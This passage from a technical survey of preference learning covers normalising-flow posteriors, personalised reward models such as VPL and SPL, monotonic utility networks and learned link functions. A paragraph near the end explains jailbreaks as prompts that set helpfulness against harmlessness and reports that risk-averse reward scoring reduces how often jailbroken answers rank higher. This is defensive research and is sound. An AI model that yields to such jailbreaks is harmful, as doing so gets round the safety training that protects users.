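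| Wide normal curve over both peaks | 3.7 | 0.94 |

The reverse divergence heavily penalises the wide curve for putting probability between the peaks, where the posterior has almost none. The penalty for omitting the southern peak is only log 2, or 0.69, because the average covers only places where q has samples. If the missing peak held 10% of the probability, the penalty would be 0.11.

A flow can do better than either normal curve by covering both peaks with a thin bridge between them, which would bring the divergence close to zero. But training may never find that solution. If the flow has settled on the northern peak, only about one sample in 3.5 million falls south of the railway. With 100 samples at each of 10,000 steps, there is a 75% chance that none fall there, and training then provides no evidence of the other peak.

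The resulting posterior is badly overconfident. Its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 7 km north of the line but contains only 47.5% of the true posterior probability. The fit to the data does not reveal the error, because both peaks predict the same choices between flats on the railway. The error appears when the learner compares a flat 5 km north with one 5 km south, and gives a probability of almost 1 that she prefers the northern one, when the correct probability is 0.5.

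Training a mixture of flows starts from several places. Wiriyapong, Karakuş and Sidorov (2025), in *Adaptive Heterogeneous Mixtures of Normalising Flows for Robust Variational Inference*, combined three kinds of flow and obtained a better log-likelihood than any one of them alone on six test distributions, including one with two peaks and one with five. None of the six was the posterior of a choice model, and a mixture can still miss a peak if all its flows settle on the others.

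Another option is to train the flow on simulated parameters and choices, as Fen did for macroeconomic models. This minimises the forward divergence, which heavily penalises the flow for leaving out a peak of the posterior, but it does not guarantee good calibration. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes that common algorithms of this type can also give overconfident posteriors, and that the neural network can easily overfit.

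### Joint priors from an expert's summaries

A flow can also represent the prior in Bayes' rule. In *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024) fit such a flow to an expert's statements about observable outcomes. To apply the method to flats, we might ask a letting agent what share of tenants will choose flat B over flat A, and record her uncertainty about that share as five quantiles.

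The flow generates sets of parameters, and the statistical model turns each set into predicted outcomes. Training then adjusts the flow to bring the quantiles of these predictions closer to the expert's. Unlike Mikkola and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require experts to compare possible values of the parameters, which they often find hard to interpret.

Many priors can produce the same quantiles. In the earlier example, flat B costs 200 more than flat A and saves 20 minutes, so its utility lead is 20b − 2a. If the agent were certain that 73% of tenants would choose B, the lead would have to be 1. Both a = 0.5 with b = 0.1 and a = 1 with b = 0.15 give that lead, so her statement fits the two pairs equally well.

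Bockting and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts and repeated each fit from 30 random starting points. For a regression with two parameters, the 30 learned priors were nearly the same. For one with three groups, every fit matched the expert's quantiles well, but the priors for two of the group differences varied noticeably. Bockting and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in the summaries, and suggest asking the expert to rule out implausible priors, then averaging the rest.

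Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems. In the two-parameter test, a network with 202,776 trainable weights was fitted to ten quantiles and one correlation. All 30 runs used the same architecture, and they may have agreed partly because it favours certain shapes. The flow can represent a joint prior, but much of the information about dependence in these tests came from Bockting and colleagues, who gave it the true correlations between parameters. They acknowledge that real experts could rarely supply these.

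### Simple families in interactive elicitation

When the learner chooses each question based on previous answers, fitting the posterior quickly matters more than capturing its exact shape. Wang and colleagues score each option by summing piecewise-linear curves, one for each criterion, whose parameters are positive and sum to one. They approximate the posterior with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for such parameters, and each fit takes less than a second. Their program simulates many possible sequences of questions and answers to find the question that should reduce the posterior variance most over the remaining rounds. It must fit a new posterior for each simulated state, so a flow that took minutes to train would be impractical.

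The simple family is less of a limitation here than it would be in the railway example. The utility is linear in the parameters, even though the curves are nonlinear in the features. With Bradley–Terry choices and the uniform prior that Wang and colleagues use, the posterior is therefore log-concave, so it cannot have separate peaks.

The posterior over the weights can still have correlations that a Dirichlet distribution cannot represent. Suppose the answers reveal how a person trades rent against travel time but little about how much she cares about size. If size matters less to her, both other weights must be larger, so the learner's uncertainty about them should be positively correlated. But any two weights in a Dirichlet distribution are negatively correlated. The program uses the variance of this approximation to choose its questions, so getting the correlations wrong could lead it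 to ask less useful ones.

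## Flows over differences between users in reward models

The mixed logit model describes each person by weights on named features such as rent and travel time. A reward model for a chatbot has no named features. It computes a score from the text of a prompt and an answer, and nobody knows in advance which properties of the text people will disagree about. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the named weights with a latent variable z, a list of numbers that describes one user. These numbers have no predefined meaning and must be inferred from a few of that user's comparisons.

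### One reward model for many users

In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the reward r(x, y, z) depends on the prompt x, the answer y and the user's z. The choice model is still Bradley–Terry:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, z) = F(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z)),

where F is the logistic function. A prediction for one user takes four steps.

1. A pretrained language model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a vector called an embedding.
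2. A network called the encoder combines the embeddings from the user's past comparisons and returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of z.
3. The program draws z from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. A second network, the decoder, appends z to the embedding of a new answer and computes the reward.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise an evidence lower bound with an adjustable weight β:

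E_q[log P(answer | x, z)] − β KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ N(0, I)).

Setting β = 1 gives the usual bound. The program can then serve a new user without retraining, because the encoder needs only one pass over her comparisons.

The training data must show which comparisons came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) object that many datasets are anonymous and lack this information.

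Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two types of constructed user, one that always preferred the more helpful answer and one that always preferred the more honest answer. The test kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed. A model that ignores the user must give both types the same prediction, so it cannot beat 50% when both types label every pair. With GPT-2 as the language model, Bradley–Terry scored 49.8% and VPL scored 74.8%. With four types, Bradley–Terry scored 53.5% and VPL scored 61.5%. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues used the spread of q to choose the questions that would reveal most about z, which gave the same performance with half as many questions.

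### When a normal posterior is too simple

The distribution q describes the learner's epistemic uncertainty about one user, and it varies between users to reflect their differences. Four types of user can therefore form four separate clusters in z even if each user's posterior is normal, so distinct groups alone are not a reason to use a flow.

A normal posterior fits poorly when one user's answers are consistent with several types. Suppose her answers rule out two of four types and fit the other two equally well. The correct posterior then has two separate peaks, as in the railway example, and no normal distribution can match it.

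The decoder can partly make up for this. It could treat every z with a positive first coordinate as one type and every z with a negative one as the other, so that a normal distribution centred on zero would give the two types equal probability. But a single arrangement of the latent space has to work for every combination of types that might still be possible, which becomes harder as the number of types grows.

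The normal distribution is still a common starting point. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), for example, starts from the same normal posterior and standard normal prior.

### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse is a training failure in which the encoder returns the same distribution for every user and the decoder ignores z. VPL then becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this happened to VPL on realistic text. They believe they are the first to report it in preference learning.

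A strong decoder makes collapse more likely because it can predict well without z. At the start of training, z is mostly noise because the encoder has learned nothing, while the embeddings already contain a lot of information about which answer most people would prefer. The quickest way to improve the predictions is to use the embeddings and ignore z. Once the decoder ignores z, changing z no longer changes the likelihood, so the encoder receives no signal about how to describe users. Only the divergence term still affects the encoder, and this term is smallest when every posterior equals the prior.

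Kim and Kim observed this sequence in their training runs. The encoder's means and variances contained some signal at first, then drifted towards the prior's values of 0 and 1. Replacing a user's z with random noise barely changed the decoder's predictions.

The way VPL feeds z to the decoder probably adds to the problem. If the decoder were linear, z would add the same amount to both answers' rewards and cancel out. VPL's decoder is a nonlinear network, so it can learn how z and the text interact, but z has no effect until the decoder learns this.

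The divergence penalty is too small to explain the collapse. Identifying one of four equally common types takes log 4, or about 1.4, units of divergence. At β = 0.000003, the main setting in Kim and Kim's experiments on the harder data, the resulting penalty is about 0.000004. Raising the predicted probability of one answer from 50% to 60% improves the objective by 0.18. A solution that uses z would therefore score far better, but training does not find it. Changing β also had no consistent effect. With two user types, VPL collapsed at β = 0.0000003 but not at ten times that weight.

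Kalra and colleagues also report that VPL failed in simulated control tasks, and they classify these failures as collapse. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found that VPL predicted less accurately than plain Bradley–Terry on all three of their benchmarks, although low accuracy alone does not prove collapse.

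### The user with every answer reversed

Kim and Kim tested whether an encoder had learned something about users. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each user's comparisons to create a fictitious user who disagrees with the real one every time. The encoder receives the same texts for both users, so any difference between its outputs must come from the choices.

They tried this on Pets, a simple dataset by Poddar and colleagues in which all users like birds best and rabbits least, but half prefer dogs to cats and half prefer cats to dogs. They used two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 8B model collapsed, and swapping the answers changed neither the mean nor the variance. The 3B model did not collapse, and swapping reversed the sign of the mean (μ_swap ≈ −μ) and left the variance almost the same.

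Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) turns this pattern into a training target. With ℓ for the logarithm of the variance, the additional loss is

½ [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½ [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The part with the means is 0 if they point in opposite directions and 1 if they point in the same direction, as in a collapsed encoder. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1 and gave the whole loss a weight of 0.00001.

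The cosine ignores length, so means of (2, 0) and (−1, 0) minimise the loss even though they are not mirror images. Two opposite means that are both very close to zero also minimise it. The loss therefore encourages the encoder to respond to the choices, but the response can be weak.

Mirrored means are also more natural on Pets than elsewhere. In Poddar and colleagues' version, the comparisons that identify a user are all between dogs and cats, so reversing a dog lover's choices gives exactly the choices of a real cat lover. With four user types, reversing the choices of someone who values honesty gives a user who prefers dishonest answers, and the data contain no such person. The reversed user still helps the encoder to separate a person's choices from the texts she saw, but the mirrored z may not describe any real user.

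### The Preferential Inverse Autoregressive Flow

SPL next passes the normal sample z₀ through an inverse autoregressive flow, which can quickly compute the density of its own samples.

An ordinary conditional flow would receive one context vector c, an additional output of the encoder, and use it to set both the shift and the scale of each step. This could destroy the mirroring, so Kim and Kim run the encoder on the reversed comparisons as well and split the context in two:

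c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap).

Reversing every answer exchanges c and c_swap, which changes the sign of c_d and leaves c_s as it was. The Preferential Inverse Autoregressive Flow uses c_d only for the shift and c_s only for the scale:

z_k = μ_k(z_{k−1}, c_d) + σ_k(z_{k−1}, c_s) ⊙ z_{k−1}.

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the networks μ_k and σ_k compute each coordinate's shift and scale from the earlier coordinates of z_{k−1}. The log-density falls by the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Kim and Kim use two steps and 1,024 latent coordinates.

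An example with a single coordinate shows the purpose of the split. Let c = 3 and c_swap = −1, so c_d = 2 and c_s = 1. Let the starting points be 0.4 for the real user and −0.4 for the reversed one. Suppose the shift is half its context and the scale is 2 plus half its context.

| | Real user | Reversed user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow, c for both | 1.5 + 3.5 × 0.4 = 2.9 | −0.5 + 1.5 × (−0.4) = −1.1 |
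| Split context | 1 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | −1 + 2.5 × (−0.4) = −2.0 |

The split context keeps the two users symmetrical here because the shift is proportional to c_d. If the shift also contained a constant of 0.3, the results would be 2.3 and −1.7. The method allows such constants, so the split encourages symmetry but does not guarantee it.

Kim and Kim prove an upper bound on how far the flow can depart from mirrored choice probabilities. They show that it is smaller than the corresponding bound for an ordinary flow, because the terms for c_s affecting the shift and c_d affecting the scale vanish. A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error in practice, and the comparison assumes that the decoder departs equally from mirrored rewards under both flows. On Pets, no accurate decoder can mirror its rewards completely, because dog lovers and cat lovers both prefer birds to rabbits.

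### A decoder that rescales the text

SPL also changes how z enters the reward. The decoder uses z to compute a scale and a shift for each coordinate of the answer's embedding e:

e′ = γ(z) ⊙ e + b(z).

It then computes the reward from e′. If some coordinate of the embedding reflected honesty, the scale could increase that coordinate's influence for one user and reduce it for another. Because of the multiplication, z interacts with the text from the start, so z's effect would not cancel out even if the decoder were linear.

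Kim and Kim call this adaptive latent conditioning and say it reduces the influence of z when a user's preferences are uncertain. But the decoder receives only the sampled z, not its variance, so it must learn indirectly when to reduce that influence. Kim and Kim do report faster early training and better results with noisy answers. When they reversed 25% of the preference labels, the 3B version of SPL scored 61.4% with this decoder and 58.1% without it.

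### Results with two and four types of user

Kim and Kim compared the methods on Pets and on UltraFeedback-P, which Poddar and colleagues derived from a public collection of chatbot answers. Each user type in UltraFeedback-P values one of helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness, and the two-type version uses only helpfulness and honesty. The encoder received at most eight comparisons per user. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen answer had the higher predicted reward, averaged over three random seeds.

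They also counted active units, the latent coordinates whose posterior mean has a variance above 0.005 across users. A collapsed model has no active units.

| Data | Model | Bradley–Terry | VPL | SPL | Active units, VPL → SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.48% | 99.67% | 100% | – |
| Pets | 8B | 60.74% | 75.33% | 100% | – |
| Two types | 3B | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% | 88% → 93% |
| Two types | 8B | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% | 91% → 97% |
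| Four types | 3B | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% | 0% → 82% |
| Four types | 8B | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% | 0% → 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at all three values of β and did no better than Bradley–Terry. SPL did not collapse in any setting, and with the 8B model it was about five points more accurate. Distributional Preference Learning, which gives each answer a distribution of rewards but does not identify the user, scored 57.66%.

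The improvement with two types is much smaller, at about 63 more correct predictions out of 6,042. An accuracy measured on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The standard deviations between seeds are only about 0.2, but they do not capture this error if all three runs used the same test comparisons.

The two-type results also show that active units don't necessarily improve accuracy. With the 8B model, 91% of VPL's units were active, yet it was no more accurate than Bradley–Terry. The threshold for counting a unit as active is low, since a variance of 0.005 across users is a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 1 for z under the prior. A coordinate can also vary between users without affecting the decoder's predictions.

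These accuracies are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. Their two-type dataset had about 4,000 comparisons per type, all of them contested, while Kim and Kim trained on almost 28,000 per type. Bradley–Terry scored 62% on Kim and Kim's data without any information about the user, so the types must agree on many of the comparisons, which leaves less room for personalisation to help.

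SPL needed little additional computation. With four types and the 8B model, training took 23.9 hours on one graphics card instead of 23.8, and peak memory rose from 11.4 to 11.8 gigabytes. Its advantage depends on how many comparisons each user has answered. When Kim and Kim gave the 3B model only two to four comparisons per user, SPL scored 58.1% and Bradley–Terry 56.9%.

### How much the flow contributes

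SPL changes three things at once, so the main comparison does not isolate the flow's effect. The appendix reports tests of every combination of the three changes on four user types with the 8B model, as well as a test that replaces the preferential flow with an ordinary inverse autoregressive flow.

| Additions to VPL | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | 0% |
| Swap loss | 57.18% | 0% |
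| New decoder | 56.95% | 0% |
| Swap loss and new decoder | 56.87% | 0% |
| Preferential flow | 59.10% | 11% |
| Preferential flow and swap loss | 62.14% | 94% |
| Preferential flow and new decoder | 62.08% | 93% |
| All three | 62.21% | 96% |
| Ordinary flow | 58.65% | – |
| Ordinary flow, swap loss and new decoder | 60.56% | – |

The preferential flow alone adds about 2 of the 5 points. The swap loss and the new decoder give no improvement without it, but adding either one to the flow gives almost the full improvement. Adding an ordinary flow to a model that already has the swap loss and new decoder gains 3.7 points, and splitting the flow's context gains another 1.7.

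The swap loss seems almost redundant in the 8B model, where removing it from the full method lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. In the 3B model, removing it lowers accuracy by 3 points, although 79% of the units remain active. Kim and Kim report no standard deviations for the combinations of components in the 8B model, so some of the difference between the two models may be chance. Accuracy rose from 60.58% with one flow step to 62.21% with two, but was 61.92% with four.

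Kim and Kim attribute the flow's benefit to its ability to represent posteriors with several peaks, but their evidence does not establish this. Their plots show one point per user, so separate clusters reflect differences between users, which normal posteriors can also represent. They do not examine the shape of any single user's posterior.

The gain could also come from the context vector, which carries information about the user into z separately from the encoder's mean and variance. A flow that only shifted z by an amount depending on c_d would leave the posterior normal but could still make users easier to tell apart. Training a version with the same context and a normal output would show how much of the gain comes from the posterior's shape, but Kim and Kim do not report this test.

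The tiny value of β also makes the explanation from shape less likely. For a fixed decoder, the distribution that maximises the training objective is proportional to

N(z; 0, I) × exp(average log-probability of the user's answers / β).

With eight answers and β = 0.000003, this raises the probability of each answer to the power of about 42,000, as if the user had given every answer 42,000 times. The resulting distribution is usually close to a single point, which a normal distribution can represent as well as a flow can. Even if two types fit a user's answers almost equally well, this weighting makes the better-fitting type nearly certain.

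### Constructed users and untested uncertainty

The users in these experiments were simulated. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had scored each answer in the original collection on the four qualities, and each simulated user picks the answer with the higher score on their assigned quality. The 111,272 training samples with four types therefore contain only four distinct sets of preferences. The latent variable has to identify one of four types, whereas real users may combine these qualities in different proportions or care about something else.

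The questions are also easier than in ordinary use. Kim and Kim identify each user from comparisons drawn from a fixed survey of 16, so the encoder can learn how each type of user answers those questions. Poddar and colleagues list both the synthetic users and the fixed survey among the limitations of their experiments. In a real conversation, users would reveal their preferences through questions that were not in the encoder's training data.

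Accuracy and the number of active units also do not measure calibration. Suppose one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, which gives it a 62% chance of being chosen. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises this to 99.3% but does not change the predicted winner, so accuracy stays the same. The number of active units depends only on how the posterior means vary, so it would not change if every posterior were ten times too narrow.

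To use the posterior's spread in a prediction, a program must average the choice probability over many samples of z. For a user who might belong to either of two opposed types, this average would be near 50%, while a single sample could give a confident prediction based on the wrong type. Some implementations discard the spread. The version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero during evaluation, so each user's prediction depends only on the posterior mean.

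## One-dimensional flows for utility curves, link functions and score distributions

A continuous function of a single number has an inverse only if it rises everywhere or falls everywhere. A one-dimensional flow is therefore a smooth increasing function or the negative of one. Preference models contain several increasing functions. The utility of money rises with the amount, and a link function rises from 0 to 1 as the utility difference grows. An increasing function can also turn normally distributed noise into a skewed or two-peaked distribution of scores for one answer.

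### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Suppose a person's utility for an amount of money x is u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/50). The first 50 raises her utility from 0 to 0.63, but the next 50 adds only 0.23. An even gamble on 0 or 100 has an expected utility of 0.43, the same as a sure payment of about 28. This amount, the gamble's certainty equivalent, is far below the gamble's average of 50 because she dislikes risk.

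The curve starts at 0, never falls and approaches 1, so it has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that any bounded, increasing and continuous utility function can be rescaled to have these properties. They then read u(x) as the probability that a random target V is no higher than x. If V is independent of the gamble X,

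E[u(X)] = P(X ≥ V).

In the example, the target follows an exponential distribution with mean 50. The gamble meets it 43% of the time, as does a sure payment of 28. A sure payment of 50 meets it 63% of the time, so she prefers it to the gamble. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extend the result to Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under subjective probabilities. If a person's choices satisfy these axioms, nobody can tell from the choices whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

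The slope of the utility curve, which economists call marginal utility, is the density of the target. A curve with diminishing returns corresponds to a density that is highest for the worst outcomes, so Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe a risk-averse person as someone with a pessimistic benchmark. If the target clusters around a person's current wealth, the curve is S-shaped, and the person takes risks to avoid losses but avoids risks when they stand to gain, as in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory.

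A flow with a normal base can represent any smooth curve of this kind as u(x) = Φ(T⁻¹(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Samples from the flow are possible targets, and its density is the marginal utility. Because u is a cumulative probability, it can only rise, which suits features that people always want more of. It also does not depend on the scale of measurement. For example, taking the logarithm of both the outcome and the target leaves the chance of meeting the target unchanged. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* instead uses the logarithm of the density as the utility, which can rise and fall.

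The person need not have a target in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest it might be the value of walking away from the decision, an uncertain minimum she needs, or what she considers fair to expect, but they admit that none of these seems completely convincing. The equivalence with expected utility also requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who compares nominal returns. A return of 5% is more likely to meet her needs when inflation is low, so if a portfolio's return moves with inflation, a single utility curve over nominal returns cannot describe her choices. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) study the more general rule, which includes expected utility as a special case.

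### Finding the shape of a curve

An analyst can find a person's utility curve one point at a time by asking about gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure amount x and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Her utility for x, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, is then p. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that she could instead draw the density of her target, which the analyst would integrate to obtain the curve.

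Some experts can state a utility curve directly. In *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) ask them for a bounded increasing curve for each objective before the search for good solutions begins. In brachytherapy, a form of internal radiation treatment, clinicians think in terms of desired doses and strict limits, which determine where the curve bends. In tests on engineering design and language models, a set of five options kept over 99% of the utility available in a much larger set. Because Chen and colleagues calculated that utility from the stated curves, the figure does not show whether the curves matched anyone's preferences.

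A learner that has only choices can fit an unconstrained monotonic network, the design by Wehenkel and Louppe that uses a positive neural network f as the slope. For utility, this gives

u(x) = β + ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt.

The network f is the marginal utility. The integral takes more evaluations of f to compute when f changes rapidly. The gradient used for training is also an integral, so memory use does not grow with the number of evaluations. Wehenkel and Louppe argue that the design can approximate any smooth increasing curve, because an ordinary network can approximate any continuous positive slope. They did not test it on preferences.

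The constant β cancels out of every comparison, leaving the area under f between the two options. If the flat-hunter chooses between journeys of 10 and 30 minutes, we learn about the total utility lost between those times, but not how much of it is lost before 20 minutes. Learning that requires comparisons in which at least one journey is between 10 and 30 minutes. If no flat in the data is more than 60 minutes from the centre, the slope beyond that point depends entirely on the network's design and starting values.

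Comparisons between sure options reveal the shape of the utility curve only through choice noise, since without noise any increasing curve fits equally well. Gambles reveal curvature even if the person never makes an error. For example, a certainty equivalent of 28 for a gamble with an expected value of 50 rules out a straight line. The two kinds of question can produce different curves, because comparisons between sure options measure how consistently a person prefers one amount to another, while gambles measure her attitude to risk.

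### Monotonic networks for several attributes

A learner can fit one curve per feature and add them up, but the sum excludes interactions, such as distance mattering more to someone who cannot afford a car. A multidimensional flow outputs as many numbers as it takes in, so it cannot directly replace the sum, because a utility is a single number. The flow's joint cumulative probability could serve as an increasing utility, but computing it generally requires an integral over several dimensions.

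*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) uses ordinary networks with positive weights. In the paper's setting, a designer wants the best compromise between several objectives, such as a car's weight and crash safety. A program alternates between testing a new design and asking her to compare two it has already tested.

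Their model contains eight small networks, trained on the same answers from different starting points. Each network g minimises the hinge loss. If the designer prefers y₁ to y₂, this loss is

max{0, 1 − α(g(y₁) − g(y₂))},

where the learner also fits the positive number α. The loss is zero once the winner leads by 1/α. It does not assign a probability to a choice, so the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. Comparisons leave each network's scale arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues rescale the outputs before combining them.

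Positive weights guarantee an increasing function only if the network's activation function, which transforms the output of each layer, is also increasing. Wang and colleagues chose the Swish activation, which falls slightly as its input rises towards about −1.28. Their main model therefore discourages decreasing stretches but does not rule them out. Sigmoid and leaky ReLU, which never fall, gave comparable results in the optimisation tests, so the missing guarantee probably had little effect on the findings.

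The table compares the ensemble with a Gaussian process that has no monotonicity constraint. Both models learned from simulated designers, starting with 10 comparisons on the smaller problems and 20 on the larger ones.

| Form of the true utility | Accuracy: Gaussian process | Accuracy: ensemble | Probability given to the right answer: Gaussian process | Probability given to the right answer: ensemble |
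|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 92% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Sum of exponential curves | 86% | 92% | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Linear plus exponential product | 92% | 96% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Quadratic | 82% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Product of cumulative curves | 82% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cobb–Douglas product | 84% | 96% | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty quality by the average probability given to the right answer, which rewards overconfidence. A model that is always certain and right 92% of the time scores 0.92, while an equally accurate model that always reports 92% scores 0.85. The ensemble's scores are almost identical to its accuracies, as expected if it is nearly always certain. The results therefore show that the ensemble ranks designs better than the Gaussian process, but not that its probabilities are calibrated.

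If the designer has an independent random target for each of three objectives, the product of the cumulative curves is the probability that a design meets all three targets. With the curves that Wang and colleagues used, a design at the midpoint of every scale has a 71%, 75% and 73% chance of meeting the respective targets, so its utility is 0.39. Raising the first objective to its maximum increases the utility to 0.55. The same improvement would add less utility if the other two objectives were worse, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent.

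The ensemble also found better designs than the other methods that had to learn the utility, except that a linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear. Removing either the monotonicity constraint or the ensemble made the results worse. The constraint was most valuable when the answers contained little information. In the car-safety problem, Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to utilities that spanned about 0.6, which made the comparisons nearly random. The Gaussian process's results got much worse, while the ensemble still worked reasonably well. The constraint built in the assumption that more of every objective is better, so the ensemble did not have to learn this from the answers.

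Wang and colleagues also tried Bayesian neural networks fitted by MCMC. They gave a simpler illustration with the linear utility x₁ + 2x₂. Comparisons show the ratio of the two weights, so the weights should be almost perfectly correlated in the posterior, but the correlation was only 0.75 after 20 comparisons and about 0.95 after 100. They attribute this to the prior, which treated the weights as independent. A flow would not solve this problem, because MCMC can already sample from a posterior of any shape.

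### Learning the link function

Since a link function is a cumulative distribution function, a one-dimensional flow can represent it in the same way as a bounded utility curve. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learns the link function without a flow. The method starts with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, then alternates between fitting the strengths of the players or options with the link function fixed and fitting the link function with the strengths fixed.

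The curve comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never falls. Suppose three pairs have strength differences of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the stronger player won 60%, 80% and 70% of the matches. The curve can't fall from 80% to 70%, so the algorithm gives both pairs their average, 75%. It then connects the points with straight lines and keeps the curve flat beyond the largest difference. The negative half of the curve mirrors the positive half, so the two players' probabilities add up to one.

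Yamasaki simulated players whose true link function was the cumulative Cauchy curve, which has much heavier tails than the logistic function, so upsets remain fairly common even in very uneven matches. At a strength difference of 3, the stronger player wins 90% of the time under the Cauchy curve and 95% under the logistic function. At a difference of 10, the figures are 96.8% and 99.995%.

Learning the curve often improved predictions for pairs that had not played each other. With few players and matches, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model overfitted and made some strengths too extreme, and the learned curve partly corrected this even when the logistic function was right. With many players or matches, the learned curve helped by correcting a wrong link function. A single update of the curve usually worked best, and too many caused overfitting. Yamasaki therefore suggests choosing the number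 of updates by cross-validation, which tests each choice on results left out of the fitting.

He found a similar pattern in real sports. In Premier League football (20 teams) and Major League Baseball (30 teams), the method improved predictions when it was trained on only a small share of the pairs. In professional men's tennis (457 players), it helped over a wider range of training shares. Player rankings also improved in most cases, partly because flat stretches of the curve allowed two players to be ranked as tied when there was too little data to separate them.

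Flat stretches and sharp corners can cause problems too. If the stronger player won every match above some strength difference, the fitted curve reaches 1 and gives any future upset a probability of zero. One upset then makes the log-likelihood infinitely bad, so Yamasaki mainly uses squared error. A smooth flow could avoid this. For example, a learner could take an increasing network G and set

F(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(d) − G(−d)])).

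This curve is increasing and symmetrical, and it stays strictly between 0 and 1. It would still need limits on its flexibility, because a smooth curve can also overfit.

A learner can estimate both the utilities and the link function from the same choices. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, B's utility must lie halfway between the other two under any strictly increasing link function. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the shape of the utility without an assumption about the noise family. The scale remains arbitrary, so Mikkola and colleagues could not use a learned link function to determine how concentrated an expert's belief density is. This way of estimating both assumes that the same link function applies to every pair, which fails if some pairs are harder to compare than others.

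### From one score to a distribution of scores

A learner can give each option a distribution of scores instead of changing the curve that turns scores into choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue for this because of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a person's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Answer a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the model receives only a. The share of people who prefer a to b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z).

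Hidden context z includes who the annotator is, what instructions she received, temporary influences such as the day of the week, and random errors of judgement. If z adds independent normal noise to each option's utility, the result is the Thurstone model. The spread of a learned score distribution can therefore combine heterogeneity with choice noise, but it does not include epistemic uncertainty. Only further information, such as repeated answers from one person, can separate heterogeneity from choice noise.

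Distributional Preference Learning estimates the distribution of u(a, z) for each answer. An r² statistic measures how much of the variation in utility the model's inputs explain, which indicates how much depends on hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers. Some annotators had to choose the more helpful and honest answer, while others had to choose the answer that avoided complying with a harmful request. The model's inputs did not include the annotators' instructions, but its estimates were more uncertain where the two instructions conflicted.

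This uncertainty can help detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness. Suppose an answer that complies with a harmful request scores 4 under the instruction to be helpful and −2 under the instruction to be harmless, while a refusal scores 0.5 under both. If the two instructions are equally common, compliance has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. A risk-averse rule that compares the lowest 10% of each answer's scores would choose the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that risk aversion greatly reduced how often the reward model ranked jailbroken answers higher.

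A normal distribution would be enough for that example, because its large variance also reflects the conflict, but it is less suitable for rare harms. Suppose one answer scores 1.5 with 95% of users and −8.5 with the rest, while another scores 0.5 with 95% and 10.5 with the rest. Both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.2, so a normal model gives them the same distribution, with a 1st percentile of −4.1. The true 1st percentiles are −8.5 and 0.5. A flow could represent both shapes, and a risk-averse rule could then reject the first answer, which seriously harms a few users, without rejecting the second, which greatly helps a few.

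### Learning the distribution from ratings

For each attribute of an answer, such as helpfulness or coherence, Lou and colleagues' uncertainty-aware reward model outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, with fixed or learned weights. The model learns from the numerical attribute ratings in the HelpSteer 2 dataset rather than from comparisons.

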